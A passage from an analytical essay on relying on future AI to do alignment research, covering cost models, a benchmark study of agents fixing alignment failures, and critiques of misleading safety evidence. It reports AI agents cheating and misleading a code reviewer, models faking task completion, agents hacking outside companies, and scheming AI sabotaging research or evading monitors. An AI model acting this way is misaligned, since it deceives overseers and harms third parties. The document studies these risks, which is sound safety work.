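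The model also limits how much effort is worth putting into prevention, to about 37 percent of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same limit for information security spending, which Gordon and Loeb proved in 2002 under broad assumptions. The best level of effort in the model is 4.6 percent of the expected loss when there is no tool. At *q* = 0.9 it is 23 percent, because the tool has already reduced the expected loss from 100 to 10.

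The model generously assumes that the tool's success is independent of the earlier effort. If people fail to solve alignment because the problem is extremely hard, AI may fail for the same reason. The relevant *q* is therefore the chance that the tool succeeds when present work has failed, which may be much lower than its overall chance of success. The model also leaves out the possibility that present work helps the tool succeed, in which case a promising tool could be a reason to do more now.

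### How reliance goes wrong

False reassurance can lead a developer to make too little effort because it overestimates *q*, the chance that the tool will work. Suppose it believes this chance is 90 percent when it is actually 50 percent. It spends 2.3 units and leaves a risk of 5 percent, even though it would bear the whole loss and is trying to do the right thing.

The opposite mistake does less damage. A developer that estimates 50 percent when the true figure is 90 does more work than it needs to, but the extra work lowers the risk to 0.2 percent. Its expected total cost is 0.8 units higher than it could have been, compared with 2.4 units for the overconfident developer. If the developer can't tell which figure is right and thinks them equally likely, it should plan on the average, 70 percent, and spend 3.4 units.

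A developer can also know the true *q* and still do too little because other people would bear most of the loss. If the developer bears a tenth of the loss, it loses only 10 units in a disaster. It then spends 2.3 units even when nobody has promised a tool, which leaves a 10 percent risk of disaster. A correct promise of a tool with a 90 percent chance of working removes its reason to spend anything, and the risk stays at 10 percent. If the developer believes that promise but the tool's true chance is 50 percent, it still spends nothing and the risk rises to 50 percent.

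| Share of the loss the developer bears | Believed *q* | True *q* | Effort | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 1% |
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 1% |
| All | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1% |
| All | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5% |
| A tenth | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 10% |
| A tenth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 10% |
| A tenth | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

Overconfidence multiplies the risk by five, and bearing only a tenth of the loss multiplies it by ten, so the two failures together raise it from 1 percent to 50 percent.

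Society may be spending far too little on AI safety, with or without promises that AI will solve alignment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates what a planner acting for everyone would pay to remove existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Even at the lowest probabilities that AI experts give, the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year. Actual spending on AI safety and alignment is close to zero. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but they would have to be badly wrong to close the gap. A critic who finds a company spending too little on safety therefore can't assume that the promise is the reason.

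### Tests for reasonable reliance

Relying on a future tool is reasonable to the extent that five conditions hold:

1. People with no stake in the tool have good grounds for thinking it will work.
2. If it is going to fail, people will find out before the harm occurs.
3. They will then have another way to prevent the harm.
4. Those who would bear the loss have a say in the decision.
5. Relying on the tool does not make the danger arrive sooner.

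Independent support protects against an inflated *q*, and giving the people at risk a say protects them from a developer that counts only its own losses. The other conditions concern time, which is missing from the model because the developer chooses its effort before it knows whether the tool works.

Suppose instead that the developer can wait and do the work only if the tool fails. If the tool has a 50 percent chance of working, the developer loses nothing half the time. The other half, it loses 5.6 units, with 4.6 from the work and an expected 1 from the remaining risk. The average loss is 2.8, much less than the 4.9 from working first. But if the first sign of failure is the disaster itself, or if no time remains to do the work, the loss from waiting is 50. Whether waiting is wise or reckless can therefore depend more on whether people get a warning and have time to respond than on how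 good the tool is.

### Evidence that automated alignment will work

Some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. METR partly confirmed that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra says the people she knows who get large speed-ups from AI are safety researchers, whose work often closely resembles other machine-learning research. Carlsmith says difficulty checking AI's work would also hold back profitable automation in other fields, so companies have a strong incentive to overcome it.

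However, METR's estimate is weak evidence about whether AI can align a superintelligence. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay critical of the plan, restates the objection that the method is untried and the difficulty of the problem unknown. A commenter replied that most people working on alignment would agree the plan is unacceptably risky, but that this doesn't mean it will probably fail. In the model, the two sides could disagree about the plan's chances and still agree on what to do now, because even at *q* = 0.5 the best level of effort is 85 percent of what it would be with no tool.

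A tool's success also depends on whether anyone uses it for the promised purpose. Cotra thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that companies won't move enough AI labour from capabilities to safety. She says a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might put only 100 of them on safety because of pressure to keep up with competitors. When she gave the interview, she knew of no company that had said what share of its AI labour it would move to safety.

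Suppose AI has a 90 percent chance of solving alignment if a company makes a serious effort to use it for that purpose, and no chance otherwise. If the company is only 50 percent likely to make that effort, the overall chance of success, *q*, is 0.45, and the best present effort is 4.0 units. A company that plans as if *q* were 0.9 puts in only 2.3 units and leaves a risk of 5.5 percent. A binding commitment of computing power to this work would raise *q* without any technical progress.

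### Warning and fallback

The best hope for a warning is that developers improve AI in small steps, so that flaws appear in a model too weak to do much harm. It is much less certain that developers would recognise those flaws. The essay on the steam engine gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. It had no brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and he allegedly drove it into a wall but survived to learn from the mistake.

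The obvious fallback is to slow down, as OpenAI has promised to do if it can't make a system safe enough. Cotra thinks pausing is compatible with relying on AI, since people would use the pause to do protective research. She thinks 12 months would be too short to get from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI safely, and would prefer the transition to take at least ten times as long. An international agreement could make this possible. In an interview summarised by Wiblin, Ord suggests that countries could verify a deal with chips that report their location, physical inspections or matched cuts in computing power. He prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause implies that development will restart automatically.

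None of this is ready to use at short notice. A company that promises to stop may face rivals that have made no such promise, and countries have not yet agreed on such checks. Ord himself warns in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that a moratorium could backfire by leaving many developers just below the limit with a growing stock of computing power, ready to race when it ends. If AI turned out to be untrustworthy, people would also have to do the research themselves, which would be harder for a company that had let its human alignment researchers go.

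### A say for the people at risk

The strongest argument that people would accept the gamble comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient considering dangerous surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could cure enough disease and ageing to give them about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy when

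(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, and many of Bostrom's fuller models favour some delay for safety work. It also counts only people who already exist, and leaves out future generations.

Bostrom's argument doesn't entitle a developer to decide for everyone. He points out that old, sick or poor people have more reason to want superintelligence early than young, comfortable people do. Ord thinks ordinary standards of evidence should apply to anyone who imposes enormous risks on strangers. He also thinks building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

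Developers may also accept more risk than the public would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. If safety techniques lower the risk, such actors might therefore go ahead when they would otherwise have waited. The public has very little influence over that decision if it relies on a company's judgement.

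### Bringing the danger forward

A chemist who waits for a better way to find drugs doesn't make the disease spread faster. Relying on future AI to do alignment research is different because that AI may itself be dangerous, and OpenAI plans to use the same automated researcher for both safety research and self-improvement.

Bostrom gives the best reason for relying on better tools in the future. Before the most advanced system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, but afterwards they can test the system itself and use its help. He expects a "safety windfall" of very fast progress for weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. In some of his scenarios, the best course is to build the system quickly and then pause before fully deploying it.

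If the pause doesn't happen, the developer has lost time it could have used for safety work. Suppose a company expects a 50 percent tool and plans to do 3.9 units of work at a steady rate over four years, but rushing to build the tool makes the danger arrive after two. The company has done only half the work, and the risk is 7 percent instead of 1 percent. Slowing down also adds risk in Gan's model, because each level of capability carries a monthly risk. Slower progress gives researchers more time to prepare for the next level but exposes people to the current one for longer.

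A company can leave some of its alignment work to future AI and do the rest now. It can reasonably leave a backlog of routine experiments to next year's agents if people can check the results and a failure would set the company back only a few months. It has much less reason to cut the independent testing that would show whether those agents are trustworthy, or to wait until they arrive before deciding when it would stop development.

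## The case that these plans make safety work more urgent

Future AI may take over some alignment work, but before it can, people must establish that the first AI to do this work is trustworthy, learn how to check its results, and set aside computing power and staff for it. A developer that expects to automate alignment may therefore need to do more safety work now than one that doesn't.

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) explains the urgency with two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, people use trustworthy AI to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable AI to improve safety further. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. For Carlsmith, safety work includes more than alignment research. AI could also secure software, forecast risks and help countries verify agreements.

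### What has to be ready

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts the requirements for safe automation into three groups (evaluation, scheming and resources) and considers failure on any of them "worryingly plausible".

People can practise evaluation, which means telling good research from bad, including research that no experiment can test directly. Carlsmith suggests writing philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, finding people who miss the mistakes, and seeing whether AI assistance helps them do better. He also suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields, who couldn't judge such work unaided, would then use the AI to try to reproduce those results.

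Checking each result separately isn't enough, because a developer could verify a thousand experiments and still overlook a danger that none of them investigated. Someone also has to judge which directions deserve resources and whether the research is broad enough. Bowkis and colleagues list this steering of a whole body of research among the important tasks that people supervise badly.

The work of an AI that might be scheming needs stricter checking. Carlsmith contrasts checking the work of an employee who makes mistakes, or who wants a good performance review, with checking the work of one who is secretly trying to make the company fail. Physicists and biologists have a good record of judging each other's work, but they have rarely had to deal with deliberate sabotage. A scheming AI could also hold back good ideas, which a reviewer can't detect by reading the ideas it does submit. In 2025,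 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and plausible that the first AIs that are capable researchers wouldn't be either. But a developer needs evidence that those AIs aren't scheming before relying on them.

These plans need training data, but alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent research and few experts who can give an AI feedback. AI also tends to be better at tasks for which developers have done the tedious work of building tools and refining the training, so someone has to do that work for alignment.

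Developers need rules for handing research over to AI agents before the agents produce more than people can check. Suppose agents complete 5,000 tasks a day, each equivalent to four hours of human work, and 50 people spend eight hours a day checking them. The reviewers then have less than five minutes per task. They may still have the authority to reject anything, but they don't have time to examine most of what they approve. The developer has to decide in advance which results need close inspection, who can stop the work, and what evidence would justify reducing human supervision.

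Some critics think this list understates the problem. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that the strategy is backwards because developers need alignment before they can safely use AI to achieve it, and that it "never pays the cost of alignment". They are right if making the first AI researcher trustworthy is nearly as hard as aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks the first task is much easier, but on either view people have work to do before the handover.

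### A short window

Carlsmith calls the best time to use AI for safety the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but still unable to disempower humanity, given the measures people have taken to prevent this. He isn't sure such a period will exist. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or capabilities might advance so fast that the period hardly matters. People might also have enough time but fail to get useful work out of the AI.

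Preparing early can leave more of the period for research. If the period lasts 12 months and a developer needs nine months to train reviewers and build secure systems, starting that work when the period begins leaves three months for research, while starting nine months earlier leaves all 12. Better security and monitoring can also lengthen the period by keeping more capable AI under control.

Developers could lengthen it further by slowing down. If people can tolerate only a limited pause, Carlsmith sees a case for saving most of it for the sweet spot, when AI can help them use the time. But he says that plans to race towards disaster and brake at the last second "justifiably invite skepticism". Restraint might also be easier later if it starts earlier, since companies and governments would have practised coordinating and built some ways to enforce an agreement.

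Carlsmith accepts that people could waste time by trying too early to automate safety research, using models that aren't good enough when they could have waited for the next one. He doesn't propose a particular way to split effort between automating safety research and doing it directly. On that question he refers readers to Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who has called for concrete plans in case powerful AI arrives soon.

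### When a better tool calls for more work now

In the earlier model of effort, present work and the future tool were substitutes, since either could prevent the disaster alone. Suppose instead that the tool works only if present work succeeds. A disaster still costs 100 units, and *e* units of effort succeed with probability 1 − exp(−*e*). If the effort succeeds, the tool solves the problem with probability *Q*. If it fails, nothing else prevents the disaster. The expected total cost is

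*e* + 100 × [1 − *Q* × (1 − exp(−*e*))].

A little more effort is worthwhile as long as 100 × *Q* × exp(−*e*) is greater than 1, so the best effort is

*e* = ln(100 × *Q*).

The table compares the two models, using the same chance that the tool works in each.

| Chance that the tool works | Best effort if the tool is a substitute | Best effort if the tool depends on present work | Remaining risk if the tool depends on present work |
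|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 50% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 51% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 4.5 | 11% |

A more promising AI tool justifies less effort now on work the tool could take over, and more on work it will depend on. Alignment includes both kinds of work, because better agents could run routine experiments but would still need people able to check them. A developer with good reason to expect an excellent AI researcher should therefore change what its staff work on, though it may or may not need to increase its total effort.

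A developer that is unsure which model applies has reason to err towards more effort. Suppose the tool has a 90 percent chance of working. If the developer wrongly treats it as a substitute for present work, it spends 2.3 units and leaves a risk of 19 percent instead of 11, which raises its expected total cost by 5.8 units. If it wrongly thinks the tool depends on present work, it spends 4.5 units, which raises its expected total cost by only 1.3 units.

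When the tool depends on present work, an exaggerated promise makes a developer work slightly too hard. A developer that believes the chance is 90 percent when it is really 50 does 4.5 units of work instead of 3.9. But the exaggeration could still persuade it to build a dangerous system that it otherwise wouldn't have built. Even the best effort leaves a 51 percent risk when the chance is 50 percent, and the model doesn't include the option of waiting.

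The tool doesn't remove moral hazard either. When *Q* is 90 percent, a developer that bears only a tenth of the loss spends 2.2 units, which is less than half the best amount and leaves a risk of 20 percent.

Present work can't raise the chance of success above some limit *Q*, and nobody knows how high *Q* is. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capabilities research might be easier to automate than alignment research, partly because developers can recover from failures in capabilities research and try again. The commenter also argued that no amount of work on automating alignment could remove this risk. If the commenter is right, slowing capabilities research would do more good than further preparation.

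### Calls to pace development in 2026

Many people at the frontier developers have publicly cited the automation of AI research as a reason for urgency. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, opens by warning that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research" and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

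SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All of them worked at companies building frontier models. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 and named Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories.

The letter asks the American government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. Developing them early fits Carlsmith's argument, because an agreement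 that takes years to prepare is of little use in a window of a few months.

The letter is good evidence that people can believe in automation and still want more precaution. It is weaker evidence about the promise that AI will solve alignment, since the signatories were worried about automated AI research in general and could have signed without believing that promise.

They also had a more immediate reason for concern. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face and had hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to strengthen its defences. Seeing an actual failure may have changed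 his mind more than any forecast about automated research.

### Research that exposes a fix's flaws

Another reason to work on automated alignment now is to find out whether it deserves people's trust. Writing in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology in 2021, Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker made the same argument about reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*. Critics had opposed even harmless experiments, fearing that the research would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Bodansky and Parker replied that an untested fix can look better than it is, and that a government in a crisis might then gamble on it.

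Their main example is ocean iron fertilisation. In 1988 scientists proposed adding iron to the sea to make algae grow. The algae would absorb carbon dioxide and, when they died, carry some of the carbon to the deep ocean. One of them, John Martin, reportedly joked that half a tanker of iron would give him an ice age. More than a dozen field experiments then cast doubt on how well the method worked and raised concerns about side effects. Policymakers and funders turned to other ways of removing carbon.

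Bodansky and Parker also point to Britain, where the Royal Society recommended spending £100 million on climate intervention research in 2009. The government funded three projects on reflecting sunlight, which ended in 2014. Britain's emissions fell by more than 30 percent between 2009 and 2021. They admit that nobody knows whether Britain would have cut emissions further if it had never considered the technology. They also accept that research on reflecting sunlight might show that it works, or might only uncover more uncertainty.

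Experiments have already shown some limits of automated alignment. Anthropic's agents far outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with a weak supervisor, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Without the experiment, people could have kept assuming that such results would carry over.

However, alignment research differs from iron fertilisation in two ways. A developer that improves an AI researcher for an alignment study can also use it to build more capable AI, whereas a small experiment at sea doesn't make it much easier to fertilise the rest of the ocean. Alignment researchers also have to rely on substitute measures, while oceanographers could measure the effect they cared about. Research on a fix keeps people from relying on it too much only if the fix's flaws appear in time, and *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes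 may leave little margin for error if the methods later fail suddenly.

### Telling urgent plans from reassuring ones

A plan can imply that safety work is urgent even if the people who wrote it carry on as before. Carlsmith accepts that the idea of using AI for safety could give developers cover to push ahead dangerously and make people complacent about the work humans still have to do. He replies that people should judge the idea separately from the effects of talking about it, and that developers need detailed models of a responsible handover. That is a fair defence of the idea, but it leaves open how the promise affects a company that hasn't worked out those details.

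A company's conduct is better evidence than its plan, especially before the promised tool arrives.

| Decision | Conduct that suggests urgency | Conduct that suggests reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Trains more people to check AI's research | Loses alignment researchers before AI can do their work |
| Computing power | Reserves a stated share for safety and reports how much it used | Promises to provide enough when the time comes |
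| Checking | Plants errors to see whether reviewers find them | Counts how many experiments the agents complete |
| Handover | Sets the conditions in advance and lets outsiders judge them | Sets them when the next model is nearly ready |
| Failed tests | Delays the next model | Leaves the problem for the next model to solve |

No single row is decisive. A company might lose researchers because a rival pays better, or reserve computing power that it then uses badly. Outsiders can learn little from a company building an automated researcher, because it would want one for capabilities research anyway.

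A company's actions are the strongest evidence that it treats safety as urgent when a company that doesn't would be unlikely to take them. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company treats safety as urgent. If 90 percent of urgent companies would endorse an open letter but 70 percent of the others would too, an endorsement raises that chance only to 56 percent. If 60 percent of urgent companies would reserve computing power for safety work and report its use, compared with 10 percent of the others, doing so raises the chance to 86 percent.

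## How early results can reassure more than they should

Research results can make alignment look less urgent, sometimes for good reason. In August 2026 Anthropic released some of the best evidence so far that AI agents can make other models better aligned. Chen and colleagues, who carried out the study through the Anthropic Fellows Program, answered a narrow question well, but readers could easily mistake their result for the answer to a much harder one.

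### Ten measurable failures

Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, one at a time. The agents tried to fix small open models that were far weaker than Claude.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared a leaderboard and could build on one another's code. The rules banned them from using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model, and another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read their code to enforce these bans.

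Each benchmark's score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed. For example, a model that starts at 40 percent and reaches 70 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve. The table gives the best result for each failure, from the charts in Anthropic's copy of the technical report.

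| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
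| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents could have found tricks that worked only on these benchmarks, so the researchers hid one more benchmark per failure from them. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations. These checks are good evidence that the agents changed how the models behave.

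The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven of the failures they covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see a score and try again, while the agents usually tried 150 or more methods and kept the best. Chen and colleagues point out that taking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' performance, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

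Anthropic repeats that caution in its announcement, but its main example makes the agents' lead over humans look very large. The example, on deception, compares the agents' best methods, which closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs, with the average human proposal, which closed 20 percent. Above that example, Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

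Another experiment came closer to the plan of having AI align its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best data had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But this time the agents optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent check. Opus 4.8 was also only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 against 156 on a general index of AI ability. Chen and colleagues warn that the finding "does not directly apply to overall alignment", because they measured only the ten failures.

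### What the scores leave out

A fix for one failure may damage something else. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. But the tests were small, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points for the check to detect it. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues explain that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Anthropic's announcement, however, says that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities".

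The hidden benchmarks are also limited, because Chen and colleagues chose them to test the same cause of failure in a new setting. Their deception tests, for example, cover a model that lies under pressure, but not one that lies because someone told it to. This was a sensible way to test whether a fix generalizes, but it can't show whether the model would deceive people for some other reason.

Chen and colleagues leave other questions open besides fuzzy research tasks. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures are so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them, so the agents have nothing to optimise. Harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, and each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes. The researchers fear that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

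They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan (some runs fell into more than one group). None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the count includes only the cheating they caught, with a monitor that relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it found most of the cheating, but warns that the same monitor might not work on future models.

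### How the wording became more careful

The technical report's two titles belong to different versions. The version with "Reliably" in its title appears to be the earlier one, and the version with "Well-characterized" is more modest in other ways too.

| Subject | Apparently earlier wording | Apparently later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the models' abilities | "preserving general capability" | "largely preserving general capability" |
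| What the human researchers developed | "methods" | "one-shot methods" |
| What decides whether a fix works | "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" | "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" |

The Anthropic blog version has the old title but already uses "largely preserving" in its summary, which suggests the text was revised in stages. The last change matters most for the wider argument. People choose the benchmarks, and AI models grade some of the answers, so the work depends on fallible judgement even before an agent runs its first experiment.

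The revisions count in the authors' favour, and the earlier version had already limited its conclusion to well-characterized failures. Anthropic's earlier experiment on weak supervisors could also mislead a hurried reader. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that "automating this kind of research is already practical", by which they mean research like their own, where the agents can see from a numerical score how well they are doing.

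### How sound research could support a wrong assessment

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, the AI Security Institute's paper of May 2026, explains how a large body of such results could mislead people. The paper is about a developer that wrongly believes it has succeeded, even though its AI researchers have no hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibilities that an AI researcher sabotages the work or that people and AI together find no way to align the next model. In the second case, the developer would at least know that it had failed.

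The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can directly check the judgements about alignment that matter most.
2. The errors that survive review are concentrated where reviewers are weakest.
3. Different pieces of evidence can be wrong for the same reason.
4. People may not discover a mistaken safety assessment in time to correct it.

Early results can reassure more than they should because researchers rely on substitute measures. They can also mislead because of how developers train AI systems to do research. If developers reward work that reviewers approve of, the AI learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose a collection of studies contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 percent, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 percent. They find 74 errors and miss 26. Further training then cuts the obvious errors to 10 but leaves the subtle ones unchanged. Reviewers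 now find 11 errors and miss 19. The number they find has fallen by 85 percent but the number they miss has fallen by only 27 percent, so the research appears to have improved far more than it has.

AI can also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can detect that it is in a test. Future agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

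Current models already make simpler errors. The paper cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. The tests show that models sometimes misreport their work, but not that the errors would escape review, since people caught these cases.

### Five tests, or one test five times

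The third premise concerns how a developer combines its evidence. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a model is safe, and it passes five tests. A safe model is three times as likely as an unsafe one to pass each test. If the tests are independent, the odds that the model is safe are

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1,

which leaves a 1 in 244, or 0.4 percent, chance that it is unsafe. If all five really repeat one test, the last four add nothing. The odds are 3 to 1 and the chance that the model is unsafe is 25 percent. Both observers have seen five passes and no failures, and every individual result is correct.

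Even a small chance that the tests repeat one another makes passing them much less reassuring. Suppose a safe model passes each test 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 30 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the five tests are really one, a model that passes all five has about a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, 12 times what it would be if the tests were known to be independent. If the model instead passed 20 out of 20 tests of the same kind, the chance would rise to about 13 percent. Even a safe model would probably fail some of 20 independent tests, so a perfect record would suggest that the tests were repeating one another.

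Real studies usually fall between these extremes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten can fail. AIs that do research may share training data and internal parameters, and human reviewers may share assumptions. The links between studies can also change suddenly, such as when a new model gains an ability that many earlier studies had assumed it lacked.

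Chen and colleagues' study contains some of these links. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code and confirmed the cases of cheating, while another Claude model ran and judged the Petri conversations. If these models share a blind spot, several safeguards could miss the same problem. Some benchmarks are more independent because they use fixed rules instead of an AI judge.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers can reduce the danger of a misleading assessment by mapping which studies share assumptions, condensing a large body of research into a few results that people can examine closely, and hiding errors in a collection of papers to see what reviewers miss. They don't estimate how likely a misleading assessment is. They accept that human research also contains hidden and related errors, but claim that these will probably be harder to find in automated work.

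### Experts who became less worried

Some experts had become less worried before the August study appeared. They doubt the fourth premise, that a serious mistake would be discovered too late. According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left the field, thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. He argues that progress has been smooth, and that new models cost so much and improve so gradually in training that no single one will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. He also thinks training on human writing gives models a fairly good understanding of human values. In 2019, researchers were still debating whether AI could acquire such an understanding at all.

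David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent for similar reasons. He found current models more aligned than he had expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones.

Changing one's mind in response to good evidence isn't false reassurance. Dalrymple's estimated odds of extinction fell by a factor of about 12, using the middle of each range. Two or three independent pieces of evidence, each favouring safety three to one, would justify a change of that size. He had seen several encouraging developments, so the change isn't obviously too large. But nearly all of them come from models that people can still supervise. If that supervision breaks down once AI is much more capable than people, many of these results will lose their value as evidence at the same time.

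Gradual progress is a good answer to Bowkis and colleagues if mistakes show up while they are still small. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, people noticed, contained the attack and could learn from it. But people have to see a failure to correct it this way, and a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would give much less warning.

Other researchers welcome the same progress without concluding that the work is nearly done. Jan Leike cautions that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of using AI to help supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but he expects a lot to break down once models far exceed human ability. He has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7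 percent, but only with the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Quoting the 7 percent without those conditions would make his argument for precaution sound like reassurance. Evan Hubinger, who still called alignment unsolved in 2025, agrees that supervising systems smarter than people is the crucial problem.

### Starting with the work people can measure

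Chen and colleagues give a good reason not to rule out automation because of these dangers. They describe fixing well-measured failures as "comparatively safe to automate", because people choose in advance the evaluations that determine whether a method works. This fits Bowkis and colleagues' argument, which is mainly about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Using agents to fix well-measured failures also comes close to meeting the earlier tests for reasonable reliance, since people can check a small model before release and discard it if the fix fails.

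The benefits could be large because prompt injection and privacy violations already harm people, and the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the study paid its human researchers. Chen and colleagues recommend that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. This would give human researchers more time for problems that have no benchmark.

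Work that looks measurable can still involve difficult judgements. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent searching for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic situation and how to interpret what happens. Agents may also begin to design the measures, and a flaw in one would affect every study that used it.

Automating the measurable work first can also distort people's sense of overall progress. Suppose a company completes 50 studies a year on measurable failures and ten on problems that are hard to judge. Agents then make the measurable work ten times faster, so the company completes 510 studies a year instead of 60, but still only ten on the hard-to-judge problems. If it reports only the total, safety research appears to be moving more than eight times faster, and readers can't see that work on the hard-to-judge problems hasn't sped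 up.

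## Developers' conflict of interest in judging their own plans

Outsiders get much of their information about automated alignment from developers, including how well it works so far and whether it is likely to work on later models. But the people who provide this information often own shares in the companies, work on the plans themselves, or need investors to fund the plans.

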